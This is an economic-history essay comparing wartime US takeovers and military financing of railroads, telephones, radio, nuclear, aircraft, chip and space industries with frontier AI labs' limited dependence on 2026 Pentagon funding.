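The government was less able to stay out of the company's troubles. In the 1914 debate, an opposition speaker who knew the region had warned that the wells were in territory that nobody controlled and the navy could not defend. After Iran nationalized its British-owned oil in the early 1950s, Britain helped the United States overthrow the Iranian prime minister. Henry notes that the company was by then Britain's largest single overseas investment.

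### Railroads

American railroads were short of capital when the country entered the war in April 1917. Their costs had risen, and the federal regulator had been reluctant to let them charge more. Their combined operating income fell from $805 million in 1910 to $679 million in 1915, according to Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*. Orders from the Allies made 1916 a very good year, but munitions plants could outbid the railroads for workers and materials, and investors preferred industry. Heavy war traffic then moved toward the Atlantic ports.

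The railroad companies first tried to clear the congestion together, through a voluntary board that by July 1917 had reduced the number of cars stuck at East Coast ports to 60,000. But by early November more than 180,000 loaded cars stood there, according to Financial History (2024), and ships bound for Europe were waiting for coal. Lawyers also doubted whether competitors could legally pool their trains. On December 26 President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads, using a 1916 law that let him take over transport in wartime.

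The U.S. Congress (1918) settled the terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. Each railroad would receive up to its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government would keep any surplus and cover any loss, with an initial $500 million. It had to return the property in about the same condition as it had received it. The companies could not raise their dividends without the president's approval.

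The U.S. government never took title to the railroads, so in effect it rented them from their shareholders. Congress also required their return within 21 months of the peace treaty, and declared that the law was an emergency measure, not meant to decide who should own railroads in future.

Treasury Secretary William McAdoo now had to direct more than two million workers. He put experienced railroad managers in charge and told them to forget their loyalty to their own companies. They shared locomotives, cars and terminals, and ignored a customer's requested route if another was faster. Cunningham judged the results good. The congestion eased within months, and the railroads carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year. About $1.2 billion was invested in track and equipment under federal control. The government advanced most of the money, and the companies later took on that cost.

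Taxpayers paid heavily for government control of the railroads. Expenses exceeded receipts by $1.12 billion over 26 months, according to a 1920s report in Time, and the government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for the six months after it returned the lines to their owners on March 1, 1920. The railroads also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance. Martorelli (2024) notes that the government did not take control of them again when it entered the Second World War.

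### Telephones and telegraphs

The military case for taking over the telephones was weaker. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the Post Office to run them, as in much of Europe, since well before the war. In the spring of 1918 the communications unions threatened to strike. Supporters of a takeover also cited worsening service, the loss of workers to the army and the danger of spies, according to Cybertelecom (2016). Congress authorized the takeover that July. The railroads depended on the telegraph, but Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) argues that no specific wartime need clearly justified taking every telephone system in the country. Burleson's example suggests that war can give officials a chance to take an industry they wanted for other reasons.

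The government gave generous terms to AT&T, the private company behind most of the network, taking responsibility for its debt and keeping up its usual dividend. The postmaster general then raised telephone rates, including long-distance rates by about 20%, and introduced charges for installing telephones. The Supreme Court upheld the takeover, but the public turned against it, and the government gave the wires back on August 1, 1919, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*.

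Buying the networks would have been expensive. An official paper held by the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, put the physical value of AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and that of the other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. Its author thought the public objected to keeping the networks mainly because of the cost of buying them during an expensive war, and that the government could get around this by continuing to lease them.

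*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) explains the return differently, arguing that governments struggle to oversee an industry when its technology is changing quickly and it needs heavy investment. It also argues that the episode shows the limits of using war to justify extraordinary measures. The point about technology and investment applies even more strongly to frontier AI.

### Radio

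A 1912 law let the president close any radio station in wartime, or hand it to a government department and compensate the owner, according to the Naval Submarine League. Private use of radio stopped on April 7, 1917, as White recounts in *Radio During World War One (1914-1919)*. The Navy took control of 53 stations that sent messages between fixed points and shut down almost all the others, according to Reason.

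Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the Navy to keep control of radio permanently. A few weeks after the armistice of November 1918, House Democrats introduced a bill to do this, and Daniels defended it at hearings that December. But Republicans had just won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, as reported in TWICE. According to a naval history on the website United States Early Radio History, Wilson, who supported the plan, must have known after the elections that it would fail.

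The Navy also did not want foreigners to control the country's long-distance radio. American Marconi, which had a British parent, was about to get its stations back, so the Navy encouraged General Electric to buy the company. General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for this purpose in 1919, according to PBS (2005).

The College of New Jersey's *RCA* describes the new company as an American monopoly of radio technology. The Navy had accepted a private monopoly, which American governments usually oppose, to prevent foreign control of radio. A government that mainly fears foreign control of AI could make the same choice by blocking foreign buyers and arranging mergers among American companies.

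### Atomic energy

The American state paid for its nuclear industry from the start. During the Second World War the army's Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, and contractors did much of the work at sites the government owned. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. This arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated.

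In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over fissile material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody else could own a plant for producing it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission took ownership of all the fissile material in the country, and anyone who had owned some was entitled to just compensation.

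The monopoly did not cover every stage of production. Private companies could still own uranium ore, but they needed a license to trade it, and the Commission could requisition their supplies. The Commission also had to support private research and supply material for it, in quantities too small for a weapon. The president decided each year how much fissile material the plants should make. The secretaries of war and the navy could appeal to the president if they objected to how the Commission handled a military matter.

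The Commission took over the wartime plants, and the act allowed it to keep their contractors. A contractor had to report on its work, accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's rules on safety and security. It could not subcontract without permission. The state owned the plants and directed the work, but it still needed the expertise of private companies and universities.

Congress partly opened the nuclear industry in 1954, when it let private companies build and run nuclear power plants under federal license, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the government still owned the fuel, and it did not allow private ownership until 1964. According to a note in the U.S. Code, that change did not reduce the government's power to regulate the fuel. Congress later provided for the sale of the government's uranium enrichment business, but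 the government still owns the weapons laboratories.

### Is AI following the nuclear path?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that AI is coming under government authority, as nuclear technology did. He says this has happened to every technology with both civilian and military uses that has changed the balance of power, and that it is happening to AI because of the nature of the technology, regardless of anyone's intentions. He expects AI to split permanently into a commercial version and a classified one for national security. One of his main pieces of evidence is the US government's February 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.

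Grogan is right that officials increasingly treat AI as a strategic technology, but frontier AI began very differently from nuclear weapons. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that nuclear weapons developed largely under the defense establishment, while private firms have driven frontier AI. Grogan's own figures also show the role of private firms, putting Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion.

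This difference would make a takeover much more expensive. Congress could promise compensation for fissile material in 1946 because the government already owned nearly all of it. In 1918 the physical property of all the country's telephone companies was worth roughly $1.6 billion at most, yet an official thought the public was balking at the cost of buying the telephone and telegraph networks. Investors have valued Anthropic alone at nearly $1 trillion. The nuclear monopoly also took no existing business from anyone, because nobody was selling nuclear power in 1946. By contrast, banks, hospitals and software firms already depend on the labs' models.

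Fissile material was also much easier to monopolize than AI is. Making enough for a bomb took large plants, and a government that owned all of them controlled the supply. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The chips used to train models are scarcer, but companies also use them for a lot of ordinary work.

Grogan thinks easy copying helps the state. A government with its own copy of an openly released model can use it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot cut it off. That would make the government independent of the labs but would not give it a monopoly, since its rivals can download the same model. Grogan's argument also depends on open models being about as good as the best private ones. He believed they had caught up by early 2026, but customers have kept paying for private models, as Anthropic's rapid growth shows.

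The nuclear industry has also moved away from state ownership, the opposite of what Grogan predicts for AI. It began fully state-owned, and Congress gave private companies a larger role in 1954 and again in 1964, as civilian uses developed. Frontier AI already has private owners and a very large civilian market.

The contractor-operated laboratory may be the most useful part of the nuclear comparison. If the government started its own AI project, it could own the data centers and pay an AI company's staff to run them, much as it paid the University of California to run Los Alamos. CSIS reports that Los Alamos already runs models developed by OpenAI, a private company, on one of its state-owned supercomputers.

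If a crisis led the government to take over the existing labs, the railroads and telephones would be closer precedents. Private investors had built both industries, and both served mainly civilian customers. The government kept the managers, paid the owners and later returned the property. Congress based the railroads' compensation on a three-year average of income, which would be a poor measure for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The 1918 law did let the president agree on a different sum when a railroad's circumstances made the average plainly unfair. Every frontier lab would demand that exception and dispute the amount. The government would also have to finance the next generation of data centers, as it financed track and locomotives in 1918.

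These cases are too few to show whether the state kept the nuclear industry because it had paid for it or because the product was so dangerous. The 1946 act is some evidence that the danger mattered more. Under the act, any fissile material that private researchers produced with their own money would also become the Commission's property, in return for compensation. Congress based ownership on what the material could do, regardless of who had paid to make it. A future Congress could treat AI the same way and claim every model above a certain level of capability. But it would owe compensation for the most valuable things the labs own, whereas the Congress of 1946 was mostly claiming what the government already had.

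## Which industries lived on military money and stayed private?

The US government took over railroads and telephones that served mainly civilian customers, but left aircraft makers in private hands even though many depended on military orders. It bought almost every integrated circuit that American companies sold in 1962, and it kept the rocket company SpaceX in business when it was small. Chip makers soon found civilian customers, and SpaceX eventually did too, while the largest arms makers still depend on the Pentagon.

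### Aircraft

American aircraft makers had few civilian customers before the Second World War. In 1938 they built only 42 civilian planes with room for five or more passengers, according to *The Jetmakers*. In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. American companies had built about 30,000 between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*.

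That June, officials offered the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, a loan at only 3% interest for the full cost of a new engine plant in Ohio. The company would repay $800 per engine, and only out of what the armed forces paid for them. It would own the plant after the war. Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down. Military orders might stop long before it had paid for the plant, and the law capped its profits in a way that made the repayments awkward to include in the price.

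Clifford Durr, a government lawyer, thought that if the public paid for the factories, it should own them. His idea led to the Defense Plant Corporation, set up in August 1940. The corporation paid for a factory, kept the title and leased it to a manufacturer, usually with an option to buy it after the war. The manufacturer bore the ordinary risks of running the factory, but the government bore the loss if peace made it worthless.

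By the end of the war the corporation had financed more than 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion and owned 10% to 12% of the country's industrial capacity. Its investments accounted for 71% of aircraft and engine production. The country built more than 96,000 planes in 1944.

Bankers and some members of Congress disliked public ownership, and the government also tried to attract private money by letting companies write off the cost of defense plants quickly against tax. Companies used the tax break for about $6.5 billion of facilities, but most of the projects were small. In 1940 the head of Bethlehem Steel said he would not pay for larger ones because the new plants would have "no commercial value" after the war, so he could not justify spending his shareholders' money on them.

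The government did not always have more bargaining power than the companies that ran its plants. Alcoa was the only American producer of raw aluminum, so officials relied on it for technical and market information. Alcoa assured them that it had more than enough capacity, but officials later estimated that the aircraft program would be short by at least 600 million pounds of aluminum. The government's chief lender, Jesse Jones, then negotiated a deal with Alcoa himself, although he had to ask its chairman how the metal was made. Alcoa would run most of the new state-owned plants and keep 15% of their profits, and the government would cover any losses. Durr resigned after Jones gave Bethlehem generous terms too. He warned that the government must not concede that it was "weaker than any of its corporations".

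Selling the factories took years. In *Republic To Congress 1945*, Republic Aviation complained that its lease forced it either to buy the government's part of its Farmingdale plant at "completely unworkable" prices or to move out. By September 1947 the disposal agency had received industrial property worth about $4.6 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Plant Corporation, and had sold $1.6 billion of it. About $350 million of those sales let the government take the property back. The historian Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), argues that business leaders campaigned during the war to credit private enterprise with American production, and that this helped them press for private ownership afterward.

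The government paid for aircraft plants again during the Korean War, partly because jets needed new equipment. Companies paid more of the cost this time because they were more hopeful about peacetime business. But across the two wars they supplied only 22% of the plant and equipment, according to *The Jetmakers*. The government also paid 90% of the cost of work in progress, so a manufacturer needed little money of its own to build a bomber.

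When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon was still the defense industry's most important customer. In the fall of 1993, it invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner later called the Last Supper. William Perry, then the deputy secretary of defense, told them to plan for a lasting fall in military spending. More than 75 firms merged into five over about two decades, and those five now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract obligations each year, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The government had reshaped the industry without buying any of it, but was left with fewer suppliers.

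Lockheed Martin, the largest of the five, made about 73% of its $71 billion in sales to the US government in 2024, according to its annual report. Nearly all the rest went to foreign customers, many of them governments buying weapons. The company still assembles F-35 fighters in a Fort Worth factory that the Air Force owns. Lockheed tried to build a civilian business with the TriStar airliner, but it needed a federal loan guarantee in 1971 and stopped making airliners in the 1980s.

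### Chips and computers

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed it in 1958 and 1959, but it was too expensive for most buyers. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) describes two government decisions that brought it into mass production. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo moon missions would use Fairchild's circuits. Soon afterward the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

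Fairchild shipped about 100,000 circuits for Apollo in 1964. Texas Instruments won a contract to design and produce 13 custom circuits for Minuteman, and by 1965 that program was buying more circuits than Apollo, according to the Computer History Museum.

The federal government's share of sales fell quickly, as these figures from History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* show. The second-to-last column is the difference between the first two amounts.

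| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Sales to everyone else ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

These figures include NASA's purchases, so the military share was lower. NASA's own share in 1965 was probably well under the 60% of American integrated circuits that FedTech says it was buying by the mid-1960s, because the whole government bought 72% that year and Minuteman had by then overtaken Apollo as a buyer.

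Government purchases of integrated circuits grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but chip makers became less dependent on them because purchases by other customers grew even faster. Large government orders had made the circuits cheaper to produce and shown that they were reliable, which made them practical for commercial computers. Scientific Data Systems, a start-up, shipped the first such computer in 1964, while IBM, the largest computer maker, did not ship one until 1969. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* describes how better and cheaper circuits found more uses, and how the new markets brought in more competitors.

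The companies also paid for most of their own research. Robert Noyce, a vice president of Fairchild, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of spending on research and development. He had an interest in stressing what companies had spent, but even if he exaggerated several times over, the government's share was far smaller than in the aircraft industry, where it had paid for most of the factories.

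Computer makers also relied on military money in the 1950s. IBM built the computers for SAGE, a network that the Air Force used to track aircraft and direct the defense against Soviet bombers. Military contracts brought in much of IBM's early computer revenue. But IBM already rented punched-card machines to thousands of businesses, which were obvious customers for its computers. It also drew on its experience with SAGE to build a reservations system for American Airlines.

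### Space launch

SpaceX needed the government most in its early years. The Pentagon paid for early flights of the company's first rocket, and NASA helped pay to develop the larger Falcon 9. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station.

By 2025 SpaceX earned most of its revenue from customers other than the US government. Military and civilian agencies, including NASA, accounted for 25.2% of its revenue in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025, according to *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026). Total revenue for those years includes xAI and the social network X, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, so the government's share of the original rocket and satellite business was probably higher, according to Washington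 Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

SpaceX's largest source of revenue in 2025 was Starlink, its satellite internet service. Rockets and crew flights brought in $4 billion of the $18.7 billion total, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). SpaceX spent about $3 billion that year developing its next rocket, Starship.

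SpaceX's revenue reached $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). More than half, $7.6 billion, came from AI, including renting computing power to other companies (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At its 2025 rate, government spending would have provided only about 7% of the quarter's revenue. The true share may be higher, because Starshield, the company's satellite network for government customers, won more than $6 billion in multiyear contracts in the second quarter, mostly from the Space Force (SiliconANGLE).

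One private customer for computing, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in that second quarter, according to TNW's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is nearly the share that all US government agencies together provided in 2025.

The government depends heavily on SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security program, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the space station. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that the government could cancel the company's contracts at will, but also that SpaceX might launch its own payloads ahead of additional government work, because it wanted the capacity for a plan to put AI computing in orbit. Most of its launch contracts have fixed prices, so SpaceX pays for cost overruns but keeps what it saves by building reusable rockets.

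The government and SpaceX depend on each other, as a public quarrel between President Trump and Elon Musk showed in June 2025. Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Both sides had too much to lose from a break. SpaceX still sees political risks, and warned investors that a change of administration could affect its contracts and that foreign customers might avoid a company they thought too close to the American military.

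The Pentagon has tried to reduce its dependence on SpaceX by paying competitors. In April 2025 the Space Force divided its next large group of launches among three companies and gave SpaceX about half of them. Paying competitors is slower than taking over a supplier, but it preserves the competition that made launches cheaper.

### What allows a supplier to escape?

| Industry | Government share of sales | Source of capital | Civilian market | Outcome |
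|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | High in the 1940s and still about 73% at Lockheed Martin in 2024 | Mostly the government in the Second World War and Korea | Strong for airliners, almost none for fighters | Private firms that depend on the government |
| Early computers | High in IBM's computer business in the 1950s, then lower | Private, with military contracts for research and machines | Large, among firms that already used office machines | Escape |
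| Integrated circuits | 100% in 1962, 37% in 1968 | Mostly private, by Noyce's account | Grew from almost nothing to $197 million in six years | Escape |
| Space launch (SpaceX) | 25.2% in 2023, 20.9% in 2025, across the whole company | Government support early on, later mainly private investors and lenders | Large in satellite internet and AI computing | Mutual dependence |

Public money did not by itself make an industry dependent on the military. Rubber and aluminum companies had much the same financing as the aircraft makers, but there was civilian demand for their products. The Defense Plant Corporation's investments accounted for 96% of American synthetic rubber production and 58% of aluminum smelting and refining. The government later sold these plants too, and the buyers could supply makers of tires, cars and household goods.

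Silicon Valley shows the same difference within a few miles. The region's chip makers had long since found civilian customers, but Lockheed's missile and space division there still had $5.1 billion in defense sales and 20,000 local employees in 1990, according to figures compiled by the historian Heinrich. The division made spy satellites and Trident nuclear missiles, and however good its engineers were, it could not have found a civilian buyer for the Trident.

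A civilian market helps a company only if the company can compete in it. Airlines bought thousands of jets, but Lockheed lost money on the TriStar and went back to military work. Government orders may make competing harder, because a company that spends years meeting military specifications, with the customer paying as the work proceeds, gets little practice selling to buyers who care mostly about price.

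Frontier AI labs start from a stronger position than the chip makers did because they already have many civilian customers, who can use the same underlying models as the armed forces. A lab that lost a military contract could sell the computing time to someone else. Labs that built models only for classified work would be weaker, because they would need cleared staff, separate data centers and continued government orders.

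The state could also cut labs off from the civilian market. Chip makers stopped depending on military money because they were free to sell to computer companies. If a permit law limited a lab's best models to government users, the lab would depend on the government even if millions of civilians wanted to buy those models.

### Weiss on the American security state

The political scientist Linda Weiss thinks the usual division between public and private hides how the American system works. In *America Inc.?* (2014), she attributes the country's technological lead to what she calls the national security state, a collection of agencies, programs and hybrid bodies that grew up around permanent readiness for war. Besides buying finished products, these agencies run venture funds, support small companies' research and use procurement to encourage technologies that can also succeed commercially.

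Weiss calls the relationship "governed interdependence". The agencies set broad goals, and companies pursue them while also seeking profit. The government needs the companies' skills and the companies gain from its money and orders, so neither fully controls the other. On this view, a company's military share only partly measures the state's influence, because it leaves out early investment and research that the company later turned into commercial products.

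Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, fits her description. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that it received about $2 million in its first funding round from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund, and was doing business with the security agencies by 2008. The Pentagon now relies on its software across the armed forces and has given it a permanent place in the budget.

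In a review for Australian Outlook, Kelton called Weiss's book a forceful challenge to the usual picture of the United States as a model of liberal capitalism. But she wanted to know more about In-Q-Tel and the government's research program for small businesses, two of the clearest cases of combined public and private roles. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *America Inc?* was less impressed and thought Weiss repeated her thesis too often and examined the security state too uncritically. The reviewer also questioned whether a country needs such a state to have a long-term innovation policy.

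The history of chips supports part of that last objection. NASA, a civilian agency, created much of the early demand, which suggests that a large, patient public customer may be enough even when it is not buying weapons. But Apollo was also part of the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and Congress might not have paid for it otherwise.

Weiss also has to explain why Silicon Valley and the Pentagon drifted apart. From the 1990s, many technology companies made so much money from consumers and businesses that they had little reason to seek defense work. Some had grown out of military-funded research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported work that led to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, but this gave the government no hold over Apple, which refused when the FBI asked it to unlock a gunman's phone.

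## How much of frontier AI's money comes from defense?

Very little of frontier AI's money has come from defense so far. The Pentagon's best-known contracts with the frontier labs are worth at most $200 million each, while Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon has asked Congress for much more money for AI, but most of it would go to chip makers, builders and drone companies, and Congress had not approved the request by late November.

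### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, requested $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The $1.5 trillion total that politicians often quote also includes defense work elsewhere in the government, mainly about $41 billion for the Department of Energy, according to figures from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

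The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion through annual appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The largest sums for AI were in the reconciliation request. They included $53.6 billion for drones and autonomy and $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", nearly as much as the $47 billion for munitions. Another $2.4 billion would pay for classified AI work, and $500 million for projects such as automated intelligence reports and maintenance.

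Most of the infrastructure money is for a plan called the AI Arsenal, which would cost $29.5 billion. The Pentagon would build highly secure data centers at several sites and fill them with its own AI chips and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It now has scattered clusters of chips that different offices bought as needed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told DefenseScoop that he lost sleep over the military running out of computing power.

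Much of the Pentagon's drone request is for things other than drones. The Pentagon would spend $16.9 billion on unmanned aircraft, boats and vehicles, $14.4 billion on defenses against drones, and $13.5 billion on logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Software that lets the machines work together would get $4.5 billion, and training and support the remaining $4.3 billion. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small team set up in 2025, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

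### What Congress has done

In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to approve roughly $150 billion for defense. But in June 2026 Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defense spending, said another such bill was "really not an option", according to MeriTalk. That month House appropriators released an annual defense spending bill of about $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026).

In July the House adopted a budget resolution by a two-vote margin, and it left room for only $60 billion of extra defense money. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). The House also passed its yearly defense authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had already blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran. An authorization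 bill sets policy and spending limits but does not supply the money.

After Republicans lost the November elections, President Trump urged them to pass the full $350 billion defense package before Democrats took control of Congress in January. House Republicans said the package would fail without matching spending cuts, and they had 16 days left in session (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). He thought a smaller bill would have to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Senate leaders had not ruled out a bill, but some Pentagon officials were already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for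 $350 Billion Defense Package*).

The Senate appropriators' draft of the yearly spending bill moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into ordinary spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. New munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile shield and F-35 fighters appear to take up about $56 billion of this. That leaves at most $13 billion for everything else, so the bill cannot include most of the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure. It adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, compared with the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wanted.

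The Senate bill was still a committee draft in mid-November. As of November 19, Congress had enacted neither the $46 billion for AI infrastructure nor the $53.6 billion for drones.

### Who would receive the money

Even if Congress approved every dollar, most of it would go to companies that do not train frontier models.

| Item | Request | Main recipients | What could reach a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
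| Drones and autonomy | $53.6 billion | Makers of drones and drone defenses, logistics firms | Part of the $4.5 billion for coordinating software |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Chip makers, builders, suppliers of power and cooling, data center operators | Fees for models that run there |
| Classified AI work | $2.4 billion | Not public | Unknown |
| AI demonstration projects | $0.5 billion | Software firms and contractors | Some fees for models |
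| Fitting AI into military systems | $6.8 billion | Defense contractors, software firms and labs | Probably the most, though contractors would share it |

The last item comes from Mondaq's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* and may overlap with others. It funds putting AI into military equipment, whether the Pentagon developed the AI itself or bought it commercially. Some of the money would go to companies that build software around the models and companies that install it.

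The infrastructure request could help or hurt cloud companies. It includes some computing that contractors would own and run, but it is mainly meant to give the government its own computers. A cloud company might win a contract to operate the new data centers but lose the rent the military now pays it.

Software also competes with fuel and training for money. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), military commands mostly pay for AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which the war with Iran has drained. In June the White House asked Congress for $67.1 billion in emergency defense money, none of it specifically for AI software. Lackey acknowledges that his employer, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from funding for AI software. But his account helps explain how the Pentagon can order its staff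 to adopt AI quickly while its suppliers receive little of the money.

### The labs' contracts

The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025 to develop AI for national security work, and awarded similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, a figure that Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) also gives. The government may spend far less than that, and the amounts it has paid each lab are not public.

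The military has since expanded its use of the labs' models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI. It began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon kept out Anthropic's Claude after the two sides disagreed over permitted uses, and by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from the company. Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and others also signed agreements in the spring of 2026 to provide AI on classified networks, but they have published few details.

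The secrecy results partly from how the Pentagon buys technology. It prefers to buy software through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many contracting rules. In 2024 it signed about 7,400 of them, worth $18 billion. The agreements do not appear in the main public database of government contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had.

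The Bulletin calculated that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine AI companies. Each had recently received an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The figure therefore covers more than the frontier labs. It counts money earmarked rather than paid, and the contract ceilings are much higher.

These sums are small compared with what the labs spend. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The full $200 million would cover less than five days of that one lease, and the $5.8 billion for all nine companies would cover less than five months.

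### How large would a contract have to be?

Based on its published figures, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over four quarters at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million ceiling within one year, and that revenue included it, the military share would be about 0.3%. The true share could be lower, because the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems, or higher, because other contractors have sold Claude-based products to the military. But even if all military sales came to $2 billion, ten times the ceiling, they would be only about 3% of revenue.

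To find the contract that would produce a given share, let C be the lab's yearly civilian revenue and M its yearly military revenue. The military share is

s = M ÷ (C + M),

and solving for M gives

M = C × s ÷ (1 − s).

On the assumption above, C is $67.8 billion. For a military share of 10%, the lab would need about $7.5 billion a year from the military ($67.8 billion × 0.1 ÷ 0.9). The last column below repeats the calculation for a lab that had lost nine-tenths of its civilian revenue.

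| Military share | Yearly military revenue needed today | Needed if civilian revenue fell to $6.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 50% | $67.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 90% | $610 billion | $61 billion |

These are yearly sums, so a five-year contract would have to be worth five times as much. At present, even a 10% share would take more than the $6.8 billion the Pentagon requested for integrating AI into its systems. A 50% share would take about one and a half times the AI infrastructure request each year. For a 90% share, the Pentagon would have to spend more than half of its ordinary yearly budget on Anthropic.

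In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion. At that pace, the full $200 million would have been about 3.6% of a year's revenue, and a contract worth $600 million a year would have brought the share to 10%. Rapid growth in civilian sales has since reduced the military's importance to Anthropic, as it did for the makers of integrated circuits in the 1960s.

None of the other labs appears to depend on defense. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. The US government provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, but mostly for launches and satellites. For SpaceX's AI business, $200 million is about 0.7% of annualized third-quarter revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, gets most of its revenue from advertising. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so outsiders cannot yet calculate defense's share of its revenue.

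### If private investment fell

Phenomenal World argues that technology companies want military contracts as a hedge against poor profits from AI. It cites a 2025 MIT study that found 95% of organizations were getting no return on their generative AI spending. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew twelvefold in a year, so the study is no longer good evidence of weak demand. Contracts worth $200 million can also do little to protect a company with commitments of nearly $900 billion. The argument fits smaller defense technology companies better because most of them depend on government contracts, although Lackey reports that the whole sector receives less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract dollars.

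A lab's military share is measured by revenue, so a fall in investment would affect it only indirectly. The lab would first train fewer or smaller models. If its products then fell behind, civilian customers would leave, and the same military contracts would make up more of its remaining revenue. Anthropic could delay this for some time with the cash it has raised. A lab with less cash might need a large government order much sooner, or one of the loans or investments the Pentagon also offers.

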